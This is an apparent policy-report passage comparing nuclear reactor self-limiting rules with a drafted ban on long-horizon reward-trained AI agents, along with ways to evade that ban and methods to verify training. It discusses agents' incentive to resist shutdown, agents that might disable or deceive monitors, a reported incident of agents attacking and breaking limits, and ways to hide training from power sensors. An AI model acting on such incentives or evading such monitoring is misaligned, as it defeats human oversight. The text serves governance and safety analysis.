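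Legislators would also have to decide how far back the training records should go. A developer could train one agent on reward, record its work and train a second model only to imitate that work. The second model would never have received a reward, much as an edited plant may no longer contain the DNA that produced the editing enzyme. The EU ignores foreign DNA that a developer has removed, because its test of equivalence applies only to the finished plant. Legislators banning dangerous agents could not safely ignore the first agent, because the second might have learned the same habits. The search-driven predictor among the five test systems learned partly from records of agents at work, so an inspector would also need to know how those agents were trained.

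## Nuclear reactors required to be self-limiting

Since 1971, American regulations have required the feedback in water-cooled reactors to counteract a sudden rise in power. The rule regulates design by requiring a physical property that makes one kind of accident much less likely, without naming a forbidden component or technique. Engineers can calculate how a reactor will respond to such a rise and then check the answer in the finished core, whereas a laboratory may be unable to tell how a developer altered a plant's genes.

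### Reactivity and feedback

In a reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, and each split releases more neutrons that can split other atoms. Engineers divide the number of neutrons in one generation by the number in the generation before and call the result k. Reactivity is (k − 1)/k. Power is steady when reactivity is zero, rises when it is positive and falls when it is negative.

Most of the new neutrons appear immediately, but a small fraction, written β (beta), appear seconds later. In fresh uranium fuel, β is about 0.65 per cent. While reactivity stays below β, the chain reaction can't grow without the delayed neutrons, so power rises slowly enough to control. Above β, the immediate neutrons alone can make the reaction grow, and power can multiply in a fraction of a second. Engineers therefore often state reactivity in multiples of β.

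A rise in power changes reactivity by heating the fuel and the coolant. Hotter uranium fuel absorbs more neutrons without splitting, which lowers reactivity almost at once. The coolant's effect depends on the design. Most American reactors use ordinary water both to cool the fuel and to slow the neutrons, because slow neutrons split uranium more easily. If that water boils away, fewer neutrons slow down and power falls.

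The void coefficient measures how much reactivity changes as steam replaces water. The power coefficient measures how much reactivity changes with power when all such effects are combined. Suppose a control rod slips and adds 0.1β of reactivity, and the power coefficient is −0.01β for each 1 per cent rise in power. Power climbs by about 10 per cent and settles there, because the feedback has cancelled the added reactivity. If the coefficient were +0.01β, the same rise would add another 0.1β, and power would rise ever faster until something else stopped it.

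### General Design Criterion 11

The Atomic Energy Commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* contains 55 criteria. One of them, Criterion 11, requires reactors to be designed so that, while they are producing power, the "net effect of the prompt inherent nuclear feedback characteristics" tends to offset any sudden rise in reactivity.

The feedback must be "inherent", so a designer cannot count a machine that drops control rods. It must also be "prompt", which rules out effects that take minutes. Because the requirement applies to the "net" effect, one effect may be positive if the others outweigh it. The criterion fixes only the sign of the total, so a very weak negative feedback would satisfy the wording.

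A company had to include its design criteria in its application for a construction permit, and the Commission wrote the accepted criteria into the permit. Before licensing the plant to operate, the Commission required assurance that the detailed design and the construction met them. At this stage the evidence on feedback comes mostly from calculation. Engineers model the core on a computer, change the temperature or density of one material slightly, and calculate the new reactivity. Once the core has fuel, the operator checks the result with small disturbances at low power. Engineers can also measure feedback in a running plant, and a Russian patent, *Method for Evaluating Steam Void Coefficient of Reactivity* (2008), describes a way to do this using the ordinary variations in the flow of water into the reactor.

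Engineers can determine the sign of the coefficient without risking an accident. But the criterion deals only with runaway power. At Three Mile Island in 1979, part of the core melted after the chain reaction had stopped, because radioactive decay kept heating fuel that had lost its cooling water.

### The RBMK and the Chernobyl accident

The Soviet RBMK reactor used graphite to slow the neutrons and water to cool the fuel. If the water was lost, the graphite still slowed the neutrons, but there was no longer water to absorb some of them, so reactivity could rise. According to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a review by the international nuclear agency's safety advisers, losing all the coolant would have lowered reactivity by 2β with fresh fuel, but raised it by 4β to 5β once the reactor had settled into normal refuelling.

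The change came from how operators ran the reactor. A new core contained extra absorbers. The designers let operators remove them as the fuel burned, which got more energy out of the fuel. The design documents still described the void coefficient as negative, but measurements that had begun in 1973 at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, eventually reached +5.1β.

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl began a test at about 6 per cent of full power with nearly all the control rods withdrawn. When they triggered an emergency shutdown, the rods began to descend, and the graphite section below each rod's absorber pushed water out of the lower core, which briefly added reactivity there. The IAEA's advisers could not establish what started the power surge, but they thought the rods had probably contributed decisively to it. Engineers had discovered the fault at another plant in 1983, but nobody had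 corrected it.

Under the Soviet rule on feedback, a power coefficient that was never positive was "desirable", and designers who did not achieve this had to prove that the reactor was safe anyway. A Soviet commission concluded in 1991 that the designers had never supplied the proof. Their safety report did not list the reactor's departures from the rules, and the supervising authorities approved it. Until 1984, the nuclear safety regulator was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. The Soviet rule was worded more weakly than Criterion 11, but a regulator willing to demand the missing proof could have stopped the design.

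The coefficient had also been measured only in reactors running above half power. Those measurements were correct, but the accident began at far lower power, where no one had taken any.

After the accident, Soviet engineers changed both the feedback and the shutdown system:

| | At the time of the accident | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reactivity added by losing all coolant | About 5β | About 1β |
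| Uranium-235 in new fuel | 2 per cent | 2.4 per cent |
| Absorption held in the core, in control rods | At least 15 required, about 6 to 8 present | 43 to 48 |
| Time to insert the ordinary rods fully | 18 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Separate fast shutdown system | None | 24 rods, in under 2.5 seconds |

The void coefficient was still positive, so the modified reactors depended on the new fast rods, which could remove more than 2β of reactivity. The IAEA's advisers also warned that the richer fuel would help only if operators did not use it to keep fuel in the core longer. Regulators who require a property like this need to limit how the reactor is operated as well as approve its design.

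### Canada's answer to the same danger

Canada's CANDU reactors also have a positive void coefficient. Heavy water in a large tank slows the neutrons, while separate tubes carry the coolant past the fuel. If a cooling pipe breaks, the water in the tank keeps slowing neutrons and power rises.

Canada licensed these reactors because of their shutdown systems. Every plant must have two that are fast, automatic and independent of each other, according to *Positive Void Coefficient of Reactivity and CANDUs* by the national regulator, the CNSC. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core with the help of springs, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. An official says in the CNSC's *Void Coefficient of Reactivity and CANDU Reactors* that the systems stop the reactor within two seconds. The maker's *C6 Technical Summary* adds that neutrons last relatively long in a CANDU, which slows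 any change in power.

If each shutdown system failed once in 1,000 emergencies and the failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million. That figure would not hold if an error affected both systems. The Electricity Forum's *Reactor design puts safety into question* reported, from a document Greenpeace had obtained, that the regulator's staff once conceded they had underestimated a measure of the positive reactivity by 50 per cent. An official replied that the shutdown systems could still stop the reaction before the fuel overheated. But an error in an estimate used for both systems could weaken both. The American criteria of 1971 listed simultaneous failures with a common cause among the problems still to be solved.

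CANDU's designers later planned a model with a negative coefficient. A witness told Canada's parliament that this would increase safety, and also that the new model would be no safer than the old one (openparliament.ca). The testimony is muddled, but it reflects a real disagreement about whether a negative coefficient makes a reactor much safer when it already has two reliable shutdown systems.

When CANDU's makers considered seeking American approval, Charak and Kier (1995) reported to the US regulator that some of the reactor's safety responses and systems differed substantially from those the American rules were written for. Criterion 11 would not necessarily have excluded CANDU, because the American criteria were binding minimums only for water-cooled plants like those already approved, and even those plants could depart from a criterion if the applicant justified it. Chernobyl had neither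 reliably negative feedback nor a fast shutdown system.

### The American move to performance-based licensing

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing in 1975, now offers Part 53, an optional route with fewer fixed design rules. Congress ordered it in 2019, and the NRC finished it more than a year before the deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026, and the older routes remain open.

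The rules changed mainly because the old ones assumed reactors cooled by ordinary water. An earlier report published by the NRC found that slightly more than half of the general design criteria could apply to other reactor types, while the rest needed changing or replacing. Builders of molten-salt or gas-cooled reactors had to seek many exemptions. Nuclear Engineering International reports that officials expect Part 53 to shorten reviews to 18 months or less and perhaps halve the cost of applying.

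*Design requirements*, a section of Part 53 in the Code of Federal Regulations, does not specify the sign of a reactor's feedback. A plant must be able to stop the chain reaction and cool its fuel, both in normal operation and after the accidents considered in licensing. The applicant can rely on inherent characteristics, automatic equipment or human action, and must support the choice with analysis, tests, prototypes or experience. A designer could therefore choose the American solution or the Canadian one, but this freedom means more work to prove that the design is safe. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* notes that applicants must build robust risk models and show that their designs meet the safety criteria.

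Criterion 11 was still in the older rules in August 2026, but it may become less binding. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, proposed in summer 2026, would explicitly let applicants depart from the general criteria without an exemption. The NRC chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), the proposal was not yet final on 22 October, when the agency completed its first major reactor rule under the same presidential order.

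In November, the NRC also narrowed the work of its independent expert committee to novel and safety-significant questions, as Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reported. This may focus scarce expertise where it is most useful. But flexible rules depend more on reviewers' judgement than a rule that requires a fixed sign does, and the IAEA's advisers listed insufficient independent review among the causes of Chernobyl.

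### Could an AI agent have a feedback coefficient?

Criterion 11 worked because physicists agreed on how feedback operates and could quantify its direction and strength. It also helped that few companies built reactors and that each needed a permit before construction.

Legislators could create a permit system for AI, as the Sanders-Casar bill would. Few companies can train a leading model, though anyone can modify one whose weights are public. But the scientific conditions for a design rule are missing, because Cohen and Turner disagree about what training on reward produces, and nobody has shown how the proposed measures of agency relate to the danger.

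One candidate for the missing quantity is an agent's incentive to avoid being stopped, D, defined as the reward it can expect if it continues minus the reward it can expect if someone stops it. If D is positive, the agent gains by resisting. For example, an agent that earns 0.6 per step with a discount factor of 0.99 can expect 0.6/(1 − 0.99), or 60, by continuing. If it earns nothing once stopped, D is +60. With a discount factor of 0.999, D is +600.

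A developer could bring D to zero by giving the agent, when someone stops it, the reward it would have earned by continuing. The developer would have to adjust this compensating reward as the agent's prospects changed. If it were too large, D would be negative and the agent would gain by provoking people into stopping it. D would need to be close to zero, which is harder to achieve than the particular sign required of a reactor's feedback.

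Of the five test systems, D would be easiest to apply to the search-driven predictor. Its search program scores predicted outcomes, so an inspector could enter an outcome in which someone stops the agent and read the score. D could not be the whole test, however. If stopping a game counted as a draw, D would be positive whenever the chess engine was winning, even though the engine can only name a move.

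An inspector could calculate D for the coding agent from the reward code, but the result would describe the training and not necessarily the trained agent. If Turner is right, the agent may have learned to pursue something other than reward. A calculated D of zero could then be as misleading as the RBMK's documents, which listed a negative coefficient for a core whose measured coefficient was positive.

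Testers could instead measure behaviour by giving an agent the same task many times, blocking more and more of the honest ways to complete it, and counting how often the agent breaks a stated limit. If it did so in 1 per cent of runs with nothing blocked, 4 per cent with half the routes blocked and 20 per cent with all of them blocked, then blocking routes would make the agent more dangerous, as heat did the RBMK reactor. A self-limiting agent would stop or ask for help more often as the task became harder. The Hugging Face incident suggests that some current agents become more dangerous when honest routes are blocked, since many of the agents that attacked faced tasks with no intended solution. However, the investigators did not vary the share of impossible tasks, so they could not measure the effect.

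Such a test would be much weaker evidence than a reactor measurement. Small violations in a test may not predict large ones outside it, just as measurements of the RBMK above half power did not show how it would behave at lower power. New tools or further training could also change the result, so the developer would have to repeat the test after each change. Cohen's objection to safety tests applies here too.

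The Canadian approach needs less theory, because a regulator can require independent ways to stop an agent without knowing the agent's goals. But a capable agent might disable or deceive its monitors, whereas neutrons cannot tamper with a reactor's shutdown rods. Two monitors built from the same model could also miss the same attack. Shutdown can be slow, too, when people must decide whether to act on an alarm, as they did in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alarm there 16 days before the agents lost their access.

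## Drafting a ban on an agent design and testing it

Nobody can yet measure an agent's incentive to resist shutdown the way engineers measure a reactor's feedback. A ban on an agent design therefore has to describe how the developer built the agent. The model clause below is an illustration with example numbers, and no legislature has proposed it.

### From the developer's intentions to the training

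A first draft could stay close to the 2024 proposal:

> No person may develop an AI system designed to plan over a long horizon.

Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that legislators should write the definition of a long-term planning agent into law and add proxies for capability. Without those proxies, the draft covers the logistics optimiser and perhaps walking robots. artint.info's *Agent Design Space*, part of an AI textbook, classes the module that keeps a legged robot balanced as an infinite-horizon planner, because it has to go on working forever. A court that followed the textbook would ban such a robot, even though its main job is to stay upright for the next second. The draft would also miss the coding agent if a court read "designed to" narrowly.

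A second draft replaces the developer's intentions with a fact about training:

> No person may develop an AI system whose training rewarded its actions for effects more than one hour later.

An inspector could check this by looking at the reward code and the length of the training tasks. The new wording covers the coding agent, which received its reward at the end of a day's work. It no longer covers the logistics optimiser or the search-driven predictor, because neither learned from reward.

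The word "effects" keeps forecasting systems lawful. A weather model learns by comparing its forecasts with the weather ten days later, but its forecasts do not change the weather. The draft still covers many harmless machines, such as a greenhouse controller that learned from the size of the crop at the end of the season.

A one-hour threshold is low enough to cover day-long coding tasks, but a fast enough agent could still seize control of its reward in less than an hour. Faster hardware also weakens the rule. On hardware ten times as fast, a task that takes eight hours today would take 48 minutes, so the rule would no longer cover the same training.

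### Why the limit is in hours and not steps

A legislature might prefer to limit the discount factor γ, which an inspector can read directly from the training settings. But γ sets a horizon only in steps. At 0.99, the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is 100 steps, which can last less than two minutes or more than three months:

| Length of a step | Effective horizon | Share of total weight on rewards more than an hour away |
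|---|---|---|
| One second | 100 seconds | Almost none |
| One day | 100 days | 99 per cent |

To give the system with one-second steps a horizon of 100 days, the developer would have to set γ to about 0.99999988.

A statute that banned any γ above 0.999 would allow a business planner with one-day steps and γ at 0.999, which has a horizon of 1,000 days. But it would ban a robot's balance module that acts 100 times a second with γ at 0.9995, although the module's horizon is only 20 seconds.

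Clock time avoids this problem but needs a cut-off, because discounting never reduces the weight of later rewards to exactly zero. If every step can earn the same maximum reward, the share of the total weight that lies n or more steps ahead is γⁿ. A statute could cap the share beyond one hour at 1 per cent. With one-second steps, an hour is 3,600 steps, so γ could be at most about 0.9987. A developer might then try to cancel the discount by making late rewards a million times larger. To prevent this, the rule should be based on how much later effects can change the training signal, whatever the discount factor.

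Simulated time has to count as well. A training program can run through ten years of simulated business in a minute.

### Narrowing the ban

The greenhouse controller and many similar machines can do very little. A breadth condition would exempt them by limiting the ban to systems that can run programs they write or can contact people or computers outside the developer's control. It would also exempt a trading agent that learned from monthly profits but can only place orders on one exchange. That agent could lose a lot of money, though it would have few ways to escape its operator.

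A compute floor would exempt small experiments. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would prohibit all training above 10²⁴ operations and require approval above 10²². They estimate that training two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations. The clause could therefore apply to both if the floor were 10²⁴, but a floor of 10²⁵, like the EU's threshold, would exempt them however they were trained. As training becomes more efficient, any fixed floor will exempt increasingly capable agents.

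A conversion rule would make anyone who turns a lawful system into a prohibited one responsible as its developer. The original training would count toward the compute floor, so a customer could not escape the ban by using little compute for the conversion. A stricter version would also ban the release of model weights that are readily convertible. But that version would probably cover every capable open model above the floor, because customers can retrain such models on whatever rewards they choose.

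Researchers would still need to build some prohibited agents to study them. An exemption could limit quantities as well as purposes, as the general purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention does. It would create a new risk that an agent built in a licensed laboratory could escape, so it should depend more on containment than the export exemptions for cybersecurity defenders do.

With these changes, the clause reads:

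> **Illustrative clause**
>
> 1. No person may knowingly develop or operate a covered system.
> 2. A covered system is an AI system that meets all of these conditions:
>    - its training rewarded its actions for effects more than one hour later
>    - it can run programs that it writes, or contact people or computers outside its developer's control
>    - its training used more than 10²⁴ operations, including the training of any system it was built from.
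> 3. Training rewards later effects if those effects, or predictions from a model that learned from such effects, can change the training signal by more than 1 per cent of its full range. The hour is measured in real or simulated time, whichever is longer.
> 4. Anyone who turns another system into a covered system, by further training or by adding software, counts as its developer.
> 5. The regulator may license research into the dangers of covered systems if the laboratory can contain the system and uses no more copies, computation or access to outside networks than the research needs.
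> 6. The regulator may by published rule shorten the one-hour period or lower the limit on operations if evidence shows that systems outside this clause could escape their operators' control.

The wording on predictions in paragraph 3 allows MONA, the training method that rewards short steps. A human overseer may judge whether a step looks promising, but the developer may not replace the overseer with a model trained on how the agent's projects turned out.

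### The clause applied to the five test systems

| Test system | Rewarded for effects more than an hour later? | Can run its own programs or contact outsiders? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Possibly, since a game can last for hours | No | Lawful |
| Chatbot | No, because people judged single answers | Yes, it talks to users | Lawful |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes | Prohibited above the compute floor |
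| Search-driven predictor | No | Yes | Lawful |
| Logistics optimiser | No, because no part of it learned | No | Lawful |

The clause handles the narrow systems well, and the chess engine needs no special exemption.

The results for the coding agent and the search-driven predictor are harder to defend. Building the coding agent is a crime, while the predictor is unregulated even though it has similar abilities and the same tools. Banning the coding agent is also a serious drawback because companies already sell agents like it. Whether the ban catches a harmless product by mistake depends on what training on reward produces, which Cohen and Turner dispute.

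### Five ways to design around it

**Chaining short episodes.** A developer could divide a week-long project into half-hour episodes and let the agent pass notes from one to the next. If the reward for each episode depended only on that episode's work, training would give the agent no reason to leave useful notes. The developer would therefore want to base each episode's reward partly on the next one's score, which would depend on the score after that. If each episode's score included 90 per cent of the next one's, about 73 per cent of the total weight would fall on episodes that begin at least an hour later. Paragraph 3 covers this arrangement, even though no single line of the reward code refers to anything more than an hour ahead. An inspector would have to trace how the scores depend on one another.

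A developer could also drop the delayed reward. It could train 100 versions of an agent on short tasks, give each a month-long project, keep the best and repeat. To stop this, the clause would have to treat the choice between versions as a training signal. That change works, but it would also cover a company that keeps whichever version of its customer-service agent people still use after a month. Treating all episodes that share a memory as one long episode would be simpler but worse, because it could cover any assistant that remembers its users, even if its developer scored every conversation separately.

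**The clause misses a model that only imitates a reward-trained agent.** The developer could have built that agent abroad or under a research licence. The clause could be extended to any model that learned from a covered system's outputs, while still exempting models that imitate people, as Cohen wanted. But developers now train models on large amounts of internet text, which includes the outputs of other AI systems, so the extended clause would cover almost every new model unless it set a minimum amount of covered output. A developer could then stay just below that minimum by selecting the most instructive outputs.

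Tests for whether one model imitated another can help only in limited ways. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes a method for identifying which of several candidate models another model imitated, using the imitator's original version for comparison. The experiments mostly used models from different American companies, since most leading models may already have learned from one another. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) needs only the imitator's weights, but it too starts from a suspected teacher. Neither method would identify an agent kept secret, because nobody would have named it as a suspect. Further training can complicate the search, and *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) tries to identify the teacher after such training from text alone. Even after a correct match, an investigator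 would still have to find out how the teacher's developer had trained it.

Developers could avoid the ban by moving the planning into the scaffold, as the search-driven predictor already does. The clause could also cover systems in which software outside the model chooses actions by comparing their predicted effects more than an hour ahead. The predictor would then be unlawful once someone added its search program, while the logistics optimiser would stay lawful because it cannot run programs or contact outsiders. The main drawback is that the ban would also cover useful products built on large models, such as an assistant that compares routes for next month's holiday and then books one.

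The repair also settles who is responsible. Osmond and Jego describe a company that puts an openly available model in a loop and connects it to a live database. They complain that the EU's AI Act does not make clear who is liable for what follows. Under paragraph 4, a company that completes a covered system this way is its developer.

But the company could remove the search program and instruct the model to write out three plans, predict how each would go and carry out the best. The revised ban would cover a separate search program but not this comparison, which the model makes in its own text. Extending the ban to cover it would prohibit almost every capable assistant with tools, because any user can give such an instruction.

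**Dividing the system among firms.** Two companies could each train a model with 6 × 10²³ operations, which is below the floor, and a third could merge the weights. Paragraph 2 counts the operations used to train both models, so the merged system's total of 1.2 × 10²⁴ is above the floor. If one company supplies the model, another the memory and a third the reward code, whoever combines them into a covered system counts as its developer.

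The suppliers are harder to deal with. ControlAI's British draft treats an individual who is partly responsible for another person's offence as having committed it, but allows a defence based on lack of intention and knowledge. A similar rule would deter suppliers who know what they are helping to build, but ordinary sellers of memory software or computing power would have to ask their customers more questions.

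If developers move abroad, a country can ban the use of foreign-trained agents within its borders, but its businesses would lose access to harmless products too, and the agents would still exist. In the interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen suggested restricting other countries' access to the necessary resources or signing treaties with them. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

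Their treaty would close this gap if enough countries joined, but mostly by dropping the design rule and prohibiting all training above the threshold. It takes this approach because inspectors can count chips and computation more easily than they can find out what behavior a foreign laboratory rewarded in training. Monitoring would begin by checking whether chips are training new models or running existing ones. The ban would also cover harmless systems, because it would apply to every new large model, however its developer trained it.

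### Making the clause enforceable in court

*The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law*, a Congressional Research Service summary, explains that a US criminal law is unconstitutionally vague if it does not define a crime clearly enough for ordinary people to understand what it prohibits, or if it encourages arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement. The Supreme Court has called preventing arbitrary enforcement the more important of the two requirements.

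In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down the part of a sentencing law that covered crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". That part required judges to imagine an ordinary example of each crime and estimate its risk. The Court distinguished this from the many laws that apply a standard of risk to what a defendant actually did. The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence in the Sanders-Casar bill invites similar speculation, whereas applying the model clause mostly depends on what happened in training.

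Some of the draft's wording is still uncertain. A general language model that scores an agent's work was trained on many accounts of how projects turned out, so courts could disagree about whether the model "learned from such effects". The word "knowingly" helps by protecting people who did not know how a developer had trained the system. A legislature could also reserve prison for clear cases and use civil penalties for the rest. The Supreme Court has tolerated less precision in civil laws and economic regulation, partly because businesses can study the rules before they act.

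Paragraph 6 lets a regulator change the numerical limits, which in effect changes what is a crime. American courts allow this if Congress gives the regulator enough guidance. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the Attorney General temporarily add drugs to the list of controlled substances, because the law restricted when and how he could do so. Paragraph 6 likewise states what evidence the regulator needs and allows it only to tighten the limits. The second restriction prevents a regulator friendly to industry from weakening the ban, but it also means that only Congress could loosen a limit that proved too strict.

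How much Congress writes into the statute has mattered more since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Fishing companies had challenged a rule that made them pay for government-approved observers on their boats. Under a 1984 precedent, *Chevron*, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court overruled that precedent and told judges to decide for themselves what a law means.

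If Congress enacted only the first draft, a regulator might announce that "long" means one hour. A judge could consider that view but would not have to accept it, and might decide that "long" means months. *Loper Bright* still allows Congress to give an agency express power to fill in details. Under paragraph 6, a judge would mainly ask whether the regulator had stayed within that power and had good reasons for its decision. A judge would still not have to accept the regulator's opinion on the meaning of "learned from such effects", so Congress should define any term that might decide a case.

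In an American criminal trial, the prosecution must prove every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt, and the law cannot make the defendant disprove one. This limits how far a ban can presume guilt when training records are missing, even though only the developer has full knowledge of the training. ControlAI's draft contains two presumptions, one about recklessness and one about substantial risk. The recklessness presumption is easier to defend because the draft lets a developer rebut it with evidence, and it does not mention rebuttal for the other.

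A presumption is safer in civil proceedings. The regulator could presume that any system above the compute floor with the listed tools had long-horizon training, and suspend its use until the developer produced records showing otherwise. Developers of harmless systems would bear this burden too, but handing over existing reward code and records of task lengths should cost much less than training the model did.

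### Checking how a developer trained a model

The records need to exist before anyone suspects the developer. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes signed statements that identify the data, code, settings and random seeds used in training and tie them to a specific model file. The signature prevents a company from attaching the records to a different file, but the records can still be false. *AIBoMGen* (2026) therefore uses a separate platform to observe the training and collect the information, instead of relying on the developer's account.

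Reward code is one of the easier things to audit. In the programming tasks of *Signed RL Environments* (2026), software calculates each reward from a signed record of what the agent did, so an auditor can recalculate it and get the same result. The record includes the files the agent opened. In some runs, an agent reached a forbidden file through a general search that didn't name it, so someone reading only the agent's commands could have missed it. If the records include times, an auditor could also measure the delay between an action and its reward. The method works better for tasks that software can score than for tasks that depend on human judgement.

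Auditors can also repeat parts of the training. In *OVIG* (2026), the company that trains a model commits to a record of the whole run before a committee chooses random parts to replay. If 1 per cent of the parts were false, replaying 100 of them would have a 63 per cent chance of exposing at least one, and replaying 300 would raise that to 95 per cent. Replay is harder for an agent whose tasks last a day and involve outside websites, which may have changed since the training.

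*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) combines replay with a log that reveals later changes. Together they show that nobody altered the record and that the recorded events can be reproduced. Even if the replay is perfect, they do not show that the claimed training procedure produced the record. A dishonest developer could keep flawless records of a lawful run and then continue training the model in secret.

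Cryptography may eventually help. With a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing the data behind it, a developer could in principle show that it followed a stated procedure while keeping its model secret. Researchers have begun to build prototypes for training, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) suggest that tamper-proof AI chips could also issue a receipt for each computation, which might reveal whether a developer had used reinforcement learning. They doubt that knowing this alone would be very useful, and they describe verifying what goals a model was trained to follow as an open problem. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), such receipts still need research before they could withstand a determined government.

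All these methods check training that the developer has declared. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that inspectors must also rule out undeclared training. They describe six sources of evidence: security features in chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors that measure power use and other signals, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. The aim is to detect work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months. Such methods might verify a rule about 90 per cent of a model's training data but not one about all of it, because a violation could be too small to notice. This is a serious problem for a design ban, since the prohibited stage may use only a small part of a model's total computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a large operator can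 also disguise a big job by dividing it into smaller ones.

Power sensors are attractive because the company under inspection does not control them. Ordinary large-scale training alternates between heavy computation and communication between chips about once a second, so power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter outside the data centre's control could detect this rhythm. In simulations, their method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs. The best disguise, which varied the amount of work in each cycle, hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the method caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small experiments, models trained with this disguise needed 93 to 267 per cent more computation to learn as much.

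Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor on a real chip. A sensor made calibration recordings of the current that the chip drew while it was idle or running a model, and software then looked for anything that differed from them. The monitor detected all 188 periods of training hidden within ordinary use, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the calibration was easy to corrupt. When 28 minutes of recordings included about a minute and a half of training, the monitor stopped detecting one method of hiding, without any sign of a fault. The test used a single chip and a very small model.

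Neither kind of sensor can reveal a training horizon. The power meter detects a rhythm in power use, and an alarm from the chip sensor means only that the chip did undeclared work. Reinforcement learning may also be harder to detect than other training. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), most of its time goes to generating the model's attempts at tasks, and much less to updating the weights. Generating those attempts could produce sensor readings much like those from serving customers. Kimpson's experiments covered ordinary fine-tuning, so they do not settle how well the sensor would detect reinforcement learning. Even if an inspector could detect every update, an agent trained on ten-minute tasks might look the same as one trained on month-long projects.

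For now, the people who wrote the reward code may be the best source on what it rewarded. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, though their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A legislature could protect and pay employees who report secret training to the regulator.

Penalties for hiding records also need to be large enough to deter it. Under ControlAI's draft, concealing information carries up to two years in prison, while developing superintelligence carries up to life, so a guilty developer would do better to destroy the evidence. The civil presumption reduces that advantage, because without the records the developer could not lawfully use or sell the model.
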